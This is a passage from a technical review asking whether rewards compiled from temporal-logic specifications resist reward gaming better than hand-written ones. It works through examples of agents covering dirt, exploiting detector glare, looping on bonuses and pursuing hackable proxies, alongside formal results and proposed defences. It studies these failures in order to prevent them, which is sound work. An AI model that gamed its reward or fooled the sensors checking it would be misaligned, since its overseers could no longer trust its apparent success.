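The penalties were for covering dirt and for holding an undelivered piece when the episode ended. Osei proved that, in this environment, the gain in sensor score always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalised events. The reported totals don't entirely match the table. A sensor score of 23 means a gain of three, but the first agent's totals give a gain of two. The second agent's totals include one penalised event, so it must have picked up a piece that it never delivered, although the paper describes the final policy as free of such behaviour.

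Half of each training batch for the second agent came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the first agent, so the penalties alone were probably not enough. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses one fixed layout and no temporal logic. It shows that a learner can find this kind of exploit, but not how often learners would elsewhere.

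### What an ordering rule would have caught

Temporal rules would have helped only if they connected the sensor's reading to how the square became clean. Suppose each dirty square has two propositions, *clean* (the sensor reads it as clean) and *picked* (the robot has picked up its dirt), and that *delivered* marks a delivery to the bin.

| Rule | Covering dirt | Picking it up but never delivering it |
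|---|---|---|
| $F\,\mathit{clean}$ | Allowed | Allowed |
| $G(\mathit{picked} \to F\,\mathit{delivered})$ | Allowed | Caught |
| $\neg\mathit{clean}\;W\,\mathit{picked}$ | Caught | Allowed |

The last rule has the same form as H2, and a designer could write it without thinking of rugs. Together, the last two rules catch both exploits, but they still depend on accurate labels. If *picked* recorded only the vacuum command, a robot already carrying dirt could give the command, pick up nothing and then cover the square.

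### Defences and their limits

**Redundant detectors.** If two cameras each have a 1% false-positive rate for *clear* and their errors are independent, requiring both to report *clear* reduces the chance of a false permission over 100 steps from 63% to 1%. If a tenth of each camera's errors have a shared cause, such as low sun, the chance rises to about 10%. An agent that gains from false permissions only needs to find one position where both cameras fail. Different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a heat detector, are less likely to fail together.

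A drone that tracks its uncertainty about the reward machine's state can look again before it releases the parcel. This works only if its belief about the state accounts for the detector repeating the same error. If the reward depends on that belief, the agent also has another quantity to manipulate. The noisy-label method computes its reward from such a belief, and updates the belief as if errors at different steps were independent.

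**Conservative labels.** The designer can make each detector err on the side of caution. The drone's detectors would report *near*, *low* and *release* when in doubt, and *clear* and *home* only when sure. If every error is cautious in this way, any flight whose reported trace satisfies H1, H2 and H3 actually satisfies them. This is because, in negation normal form, *near*, *low* and *release* appear only with "not" in front of them, and *clear* and *home* only without it, so correcting a cautious error cannot turn a satisfied formula into a violated one. The method does not work for a proposition that appears both with and without "not", because an error in either direction could hide a violation.

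Setting the confidence threshold too high can stop the task. In the noisy-label experiments, a threshold of 90% would reject every detection from a sensor with 80% confidence, so the reward machine would never advance. Requiring several *clear* reports in a row filters out brief errors, but not errors caused by glare that lasts as long as the drone stays in position.

The designer can base rewards on propositions the agent can't influence. For example, a fixed camera at the drop zone gives the same view wherever the drone flies. In a simulator, the designer can compute rewards from the true state while the policy sees only the realistic detector's output, as Li and colleagues did. The drone then gains nothing by fooling the detector. However, the simulator must reproduce the detector's real faults, or the drone won't learn to avoid them. If the drone keeps learning in operation from rewards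 based on its own camera, it again has an incentive to seek out the glare.

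## Do specification-derived rewards resist gaming better than hand-written penalties?

Specification-derived rewards can rule out some kinds of gaming, mainly collecting the same bonus repeatedly and earning reward for events in the wrong order. They don't correct a penalty that is the wrong size or add a hazard missing from the list, and the formula itself may be wrong. Direct comparisons with hand-written rewards have mostly measured learning speed and task success, so the argument that formulas resist gaming better relies more on how the rewards work than on experiments.

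### What counts as gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent maximises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

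where $J$ is a policy's expected return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

A correct formula can be hackable too. H2 is meant to keep parcels from falling on people. Suppose the drone can follow either of these two policies.

| Policy | Flights that satisfy H2 | Flights that hit a person |
|---|---|---|
| Looks just before the release, but sometimes a gust spoils the look and it releases anyway | 98% | 0.2% |
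| Looks once from far away and releases minutes later | 100% | 3% |

The second policy is more likely to satisfy the formula but hits 15 times as many people, because somebody may walk into the drop zone after the check. The formula matches the hazard list exactly, but the entry on the list is a proxy for not hitting people.

Skalse and colleagues proved that very few proxies avoid this problem. If the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for a drone that can toss a weighted coin at take-off to choose between two policies:

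1. Suppose the best policy scores 1 on both rewards and the worst scores 0 on both. A drone that follows the best policy on 75% of flights and the worst on the rest scores 0.75 on both.
2. Take a third policy that scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.9 on the true reward.
3. Switching from the third policy to the coin toss raises the proxy from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.75.

Some coin toss has this effect whenever a policy's two scores differ. The rewards are therefore unhackable only if they give every policy the same score on this scale, and so rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for policies that depend only on the current state. It still holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best one on the proxy.

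The theorem assumes a finite environment and Markov rewards. In a finite environment, a reward machine meets both conditions, because the product process is also finite and the reward is Markovian in it. If the true reward also needs a finite memory, the designer can add that memory to the state too. A formula-derived reward is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Satisfaction probability rarely gives the same ranking, because a pass at 0.24 m and a crash into a crowd count equally as violations of H1.

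A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, however, because the definition counts even tiny reversals and reversals between policies that no learner would ever find. If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The paper's example of a cleaning robot also applies to a hazard list. Suppose the drone can violate any combination of three entries, and each violation lowers its reward by 1. If the real harms are 1, 1.5 and 2, any two violations do more harm than any single one, so fewer violations always mean less harm. If the third harm is 3, the drone can improve its reward from −2 to −1 by violating only the third entry instead of the other two, which raises the harm from 2.5 to 3.

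The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either kind of reward. In practice, the comparison depends on which mistakes designers make with each kind and how easily they can find those mistakes.

### How hand-written rewards fail

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained cars by reinforcement learning. At least 13 rewarded habits, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of results. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from changing lanes to avoid a pedestrian. The reviewers studied eight of these 13 in detail, and none separated the rewards for habits from the true objective or guaranteed that these rewards were harmless.

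Nine of the papers gave enough information for two further tests. The first compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. The second finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. Suppose a successful 1 km trip earns 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −45, and staying parked earns 0. Driving then has the higher expected return if more than 4.5 trips succeed for each crash, so the break-even rate is about one crash every 5 km.

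Even the strictest of the nine rewards favored driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would. The estimates are rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The review found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. This method catches a reward that makes the car drive in circles, but it can miss one that allows far too many crashes, because nobody can see that by watching a few good drives.

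Trial and error has its own risks. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty.

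Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants likewise rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. All but one added hints to the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the plain score.

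How well their rewards worked also depended on the learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed after training with them. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.07). A designer who tunes a reward with one algorithm and discount factor can't assume that it will work with others.

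Deriving a reward from a formula doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting. Changing one discount factor made Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's STL-based reward fail on their hardest task.

### Loops around bonuses

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents earned reward in unintended ways. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race. In StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

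If an agent receives a reward of 1 for satisfying "eventually finish the race", given once at the end, it gains nothing by circling. This protection comes from giving the reward only once, so a hand-written reward given once per run provides it too. Adalat and Belardinelli used formulas, but their monitor gives a reward at every step, so agents in their island task still had a reason to linger next to the goal.

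A reward given only once can be too rare for agents to learn from. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, because the score rewarded kills. The game's goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. According to Dharna and colleagues, agents achieve this so rarely that a reward for it alone gives them nothing to learn from. Designers then add intermediate rewards, which can again lead agents to repeat the same actions in a loop to collect more reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this under its stated conditions, whether the rewards are hand-written or derived from formulas.

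### Direct comparisons

*Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) describes the usual reward as an informal version of a vague specification, and proposes writing the specification in STL instead. A clearer goal should leave fewer accidental loopholes. Testing this would require training agents on both kinds of reward and comparing them on a measure that is not part of either reward.

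The 2016 paper by Li and colleagues on robustness as a reward comes close in design. A simulated three-joint arm had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. In a harder task, it had to visit three goals in order while avoiding three obstacles. The researchers wrote the competing rewards themselves. One gave fixed amounts for reaching goals and touching obstacles. The other was a weighted sum of distances, for which they reported the best result from a grid search over the weights.

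On the easier task, the tuned sum of distances did about as well as robustness. On the harder one, robustness did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed amounts. In a third experiment, with a real robot putting bread in a toaster, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 trials. The policy trained on a hand-written reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. The researchers tuned that reward by hand because a full search on the robot would have taken too long.

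The sum of distances shows how a formula can help. For the easier task it was

$$-c_1 d_{\text{goal}} + c_2 (d_1 + d_2)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances to the obstacles. If $c_2$ is more than half of $c_1$, an arm that is already far from all three points can raise its reward by moving further away. Robustness takes the minimum of the margins, so extra distance from the obstacles can't make up for missing the goal. However, it needed manual adjustment as well. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margin by hand, because the agent might otherwise have put all its effort into one part of the task.

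Li's team scored every policy by its robustness, the quantity one group of agents had trained on, so the comparison shows which reward worked best for training the arm to satisfy the formula. An agent that exploited a flaw in the formula would still have scored well.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, sort requirements into safety, target and comfort. The basic reward is 1 in states that meet the target and 0 elsewhere, and a safety violation ends the run. They add a reward based on changes in a potential, in which violating a safety requirement cancels the credit for less important requirements. They compare this method with other rewards, including weighted sums with several sets of fixed weights, so the comparison is partly about how to combine requirements. They report faster learning and more comfortable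 driving, and they also ran the trained policies on small race cars.

The paper claims that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. That requires every run to end with the same potential, which the definition doesn't ensure. The paper's driving example has one safety requirement, one target and five comfort requirements. For this example, the definition gives these totals, apart from a constant for the starting state.

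| End of the run | Basic reward | Final potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car finishes the lap, with every comfort requirement violated as badly as possible | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time runs out at 90% of the lap, with every comfort requirement met | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

A program that follows the definition literally would therefore reward a smooth but unfinished lap more than a rough but finished one, even though the paper ranks finishing above comfort. Setting the final potential to zero would fix this, but then comfort would no longer affect which policy is best.

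Berducci and colleagues compare policies using a score separate from the reward, which gives 1 for safety, ½ for reaching the target and up to ¼ for comfort. A single run that scores at least 1 was safe, but an average of at least 1 can include unsafe runs. Leaving comfort aside, a policy that finishes safely in 80% of runs and crashes in the rest averages 1.2, while one that is always safe but never finishes averages 1. The score also uses the same requirements as the reward, so it can't detect behaviour that satisfies them but defeats their purpose. The requirement language has no operator for order, so the study doesn't test rules like H2. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) later adapted the method by turning the safety requirements into constraints and shaping the reward only for target and comfort.

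Other results are mixed. In Adalat and Belardinelli's tests, hand-written rewards gave the best task completion in nine of 12 environments. In their 2023 experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues compared their automaton-based reward only with other rewards derived from specifications, so the results don't show how it compares with hand-written ones.

Bacchiani's test with the interruption button did measure gaming, and the formula prevented it. But the task reward it was compared with had no penalty for pressing the button. A hand-written penalty might have worked just as well, so the result shows only that it helps to include the hazard in the reward.

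### Comparison by type of failure

| Failure | What a specification does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus loops | Removes them if the reward comes once per run | Payments at every step can bring them back |
| Wrong order of events | Removes the failure if the formula states the order | The policy must see the machine's state |
| Mispriced hazards | Leaves them alone | The designer still chooses penalties, weights or limits |
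| Missing hazards | Makes omissions from the list easier to find | A hazard that nobody listed stays missing |
| Wrong formulas | Introduces this failure, but makes it possible to test for it before training | Somebody has to supply good test cases |
| Vacuity | Makes it easier to find | The agent can still avoid or silence the trigger |
| Fooled detectors | Leaves them alone | Both kinds of reward depend on the same sensors |

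For ordering rules, the advantage of specifications is mostly practical. The hand-written reward for the toaster task also had a memory, which recorded whether the gripper had reached the slot. A designer can write one such rule by hand without much trouble, but with dozens of rules, a program that compiles formulas is less likely than a designer to set a memory bit wrongly.

Setting the relative sizes of rewards and penalties is the clearest case in which formulas don't help. Suppose a car earns 1 for satisfying "arrive and never crash" and 0 otherwise. A parked car and a crashed car both earn 0, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as any trips succeed. The rewards that Knox's team criticised had much the same fault. With "never crash" alone, driving can never earn more than staying parked. Neither formula contains a tolerable crash rate, so the designer has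 to add one. With the rewards in the H2 machine described earlier, and ignoring discounting, attempting a delivery has a higher expected reward than staying on the charger even if the drone breaks H2 on 9% of attempts.

Specifications make it easier to find hazards that the reward leaves out, because a program can check that every entry in the hazard analysis has a formula and that every formula is used in the reward. A weighted sum that a team has adjusted for months may have no traceable link to the analysis. But the program can't detect hazards missing from the analysis itself, such as people entering the drop zone after the drone has scanned it. An analyst has to think of that case or see it happen in a test.

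### Does a separate audit help?

Perhaps the best argument for using a formula is that people can check it before training an agent. In the toaster experiment, one part of the formula requires the arm never to hit the table or the toaster. For this part, the reward printed in the paper takes the larger of the two margins, although the paper's own rules call for the smaller. Taken literally, the reward treats the rule as broken only when the arm is inside both regions at once. This may be just a misprint, since the trained robot did the task, but a reader can find it by comparing the reward with the formula. The hand-written reward for the same task has no formula to check it against, so a wrong weight shows up only in the robot's behaviour.

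However, Siu and colleagues found that people are poor at judging formulas by reading them, so an audit in which experts only read the formulas is weak evidence of safety.

Knox and colleagues point out that people can sometimes say which of two runs is better even when they can't put a number on either. A designer can test a hand-written reward with such judgements too, by calculating the return of both runs and checking that the preferred run scores higher. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of runs. The metric may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

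A safety team can audit both kinds of reward without training an agent, but formulas allow two stronger checks. First, the team can test a formula on a single run, because the run either satisfies or violates it regardless of the penalties and the discount factor. With a hand-written sum, a return of −3 means little until the team compares it with other runs. Second, a program can search all possible traces for one that satisfies one formula and violates another. If two analysts translate H2 independently and one uses the faulty "too early" rule, the program will produce a trace such as flight B, and the team can decide whether to allow it. This check fails if both analysts make the same mistake, which is a real risk with common errors such as a missing "always".

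These checks cover what counts as a violation, but not how the agent weighs a violation against everything else. A team could prove its formula for "never crash" correct and still attach a penalty as lenient as those in the driving papers. It should therefore also calculate the violation rate below which acting earns the agent more reward than staying idle, which takes a few lines of arithmetic for either kind of reward.
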